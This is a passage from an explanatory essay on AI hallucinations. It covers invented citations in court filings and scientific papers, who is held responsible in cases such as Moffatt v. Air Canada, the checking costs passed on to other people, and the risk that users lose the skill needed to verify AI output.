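*A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a similar case after Deloitte's, in which KPMG published a report that turned out to be full of hallucinations.

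The problem is also widespread in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. They were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career researchers. Journals and the moderators of preprint sites, where researchers post papers before peer review, caught only a fraction of them.

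An invented reference shows that nobody opened the source before publication, which is a good reason to doubt the references next to it.

### Who answers for the error

No one vouches for an AI answer by default, but in these court cases the person who submitted it had to. Will ruled in the Delaware case that lawyers must verify their legal arguments themselves and can't delegate this to a paralegal, let alone an AI program. This also applies when the AI product is made for lawyers. Vaquill describes another 2026 ruling, *Farris*, in which a lawyer had used such a product and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk of errors remained.

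Courts still distinguish between the people involved. Will initially required the Delaware lawyer's firm to explain itself too, but she spared it because of its policy and training. In a federal case in Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules over a document citing authorities invented by AI, but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

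A company that offers customers a chatbot may be held responsible for what it tells them. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline didn't give such refunds after travel, as another page of its website explained, and it refused his application.

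Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct page, and Moffatt had skipped a check that would have taken a minute, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

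The ruling has limits. A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably an older kind of system. The case also concerned what an airline told its own customer about its own fares. The translator could make a similar argument if her client's own chatbot told her the wrong tax rate. The argument would be much harder to make against the developer of a general-purpose assistant that has no connection with the client and warns users about mistakes.

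Making users responsible gives them a reason to check, which helped in both sets of experiments. It helps less when people lack the knowledge to check properly, and in American courts most of the recorded cases involve people without a lawyer. They can look up whether a cited case exists, for example with free tools from Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, but judging whether it supports their argument is much harder without legal training.

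### Costs passed on to other people

By the time a court decides who is responsible for a mistake, other people have already spent time on it. In the Delaware case, the opposing lawyers looked up the citations and described the errors in their reply, then had to write a letter about the errors that remained after the correction. Will wrote an eight-page order asking the lawyer and his firm for sworn explanations, and later a ruling on the penalty. The plaintiffs won the underlying dispute despite the false citations, but the $2,500 penalty is unlikely to cover the hours everyone else spent.

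*AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked AI output to a debt, because skipping the check saves time now but leaves work to correct the output later. Unlike an ordinary debt, that work often falls on someone other than the person who skipped the check, such as a judge, a teacher or a colleague. The article offers a way to think about this burden and draws on existing evidence from several professions, but it doesn't measure the burden's overall size.

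The waste comes partly from repetition. If the translator skips a two-minute check before sending her briefing to ten people, and all ten do it themselves, the checking takes 20 minutes instead of two. More likely, each of them assumes that she has checked the claim, and nobody does. Her note about the unconfirmed claims prevents that assumption, but it still leaves the checking to the client.

Invented scientific references spread the harm more widely. If one reader spent ten minutes looking for each invented citation in Yin's estimate for 2025, the searches would waste about 24,500 hours in total. A reader who doesn't look may copy the reference into another paper, which makes it appear to have independent support. This spread of harm is why the economists who predicted growing use of unverified AI output recommended making firms pay for the damage.

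### Losing the skill needed to check

A second irony of automation, according to Bainbridge, is that operators have to take over when a machine fails but lose the skill to do so if the machine does the work the rest of the time. Users of AI who lost skill in this way would be less able to check its answers when they needed to.

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of doctors in Poland who began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous in 28.4 percent of examinations. After they began using it, the rate fell to 22.4 percent in examinations they did without it.

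The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The AI was also not a chatbot, and spotting a growth on a video is quite different from judging a written answer. The results make it more plausible that chatbot users lose skill, but they don't show that this happens.

Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns that workers who routinely defer to AI may gradually lose the ability to reason for themselves. Shaw and Nave did not test this. Their participants did worse when the chatbot was wrong, but each took part in a single short session, and nobody tested them again without the chatbot. If people do badly because they have stopped trying, a reason to try can help, as the money and feedback appeared to do, but it won't restore a skill they have lost.

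Using AI can also build skill, as it apparently did for the customer-support agents Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. The agents saw suggestions for problems they handled every day and could watch how customers responded. By contrast, a lawyer who files an AI-written argument may wait months for a ruling, which may never address the point she got wrong.

Beginners may be at more risk than experts. An experienced translator who lets an assistant choose her engineering terms can compare them with years of her own work, and she may still notice a bad one after a long break. Someone who has used the assistant since her first job may never have learned to recognize a bad one. The prediction that firms will run short of qualified checkers depends on beginners not learning this skill, and the studies of experienced doctors and support agents provide little evidence about that.
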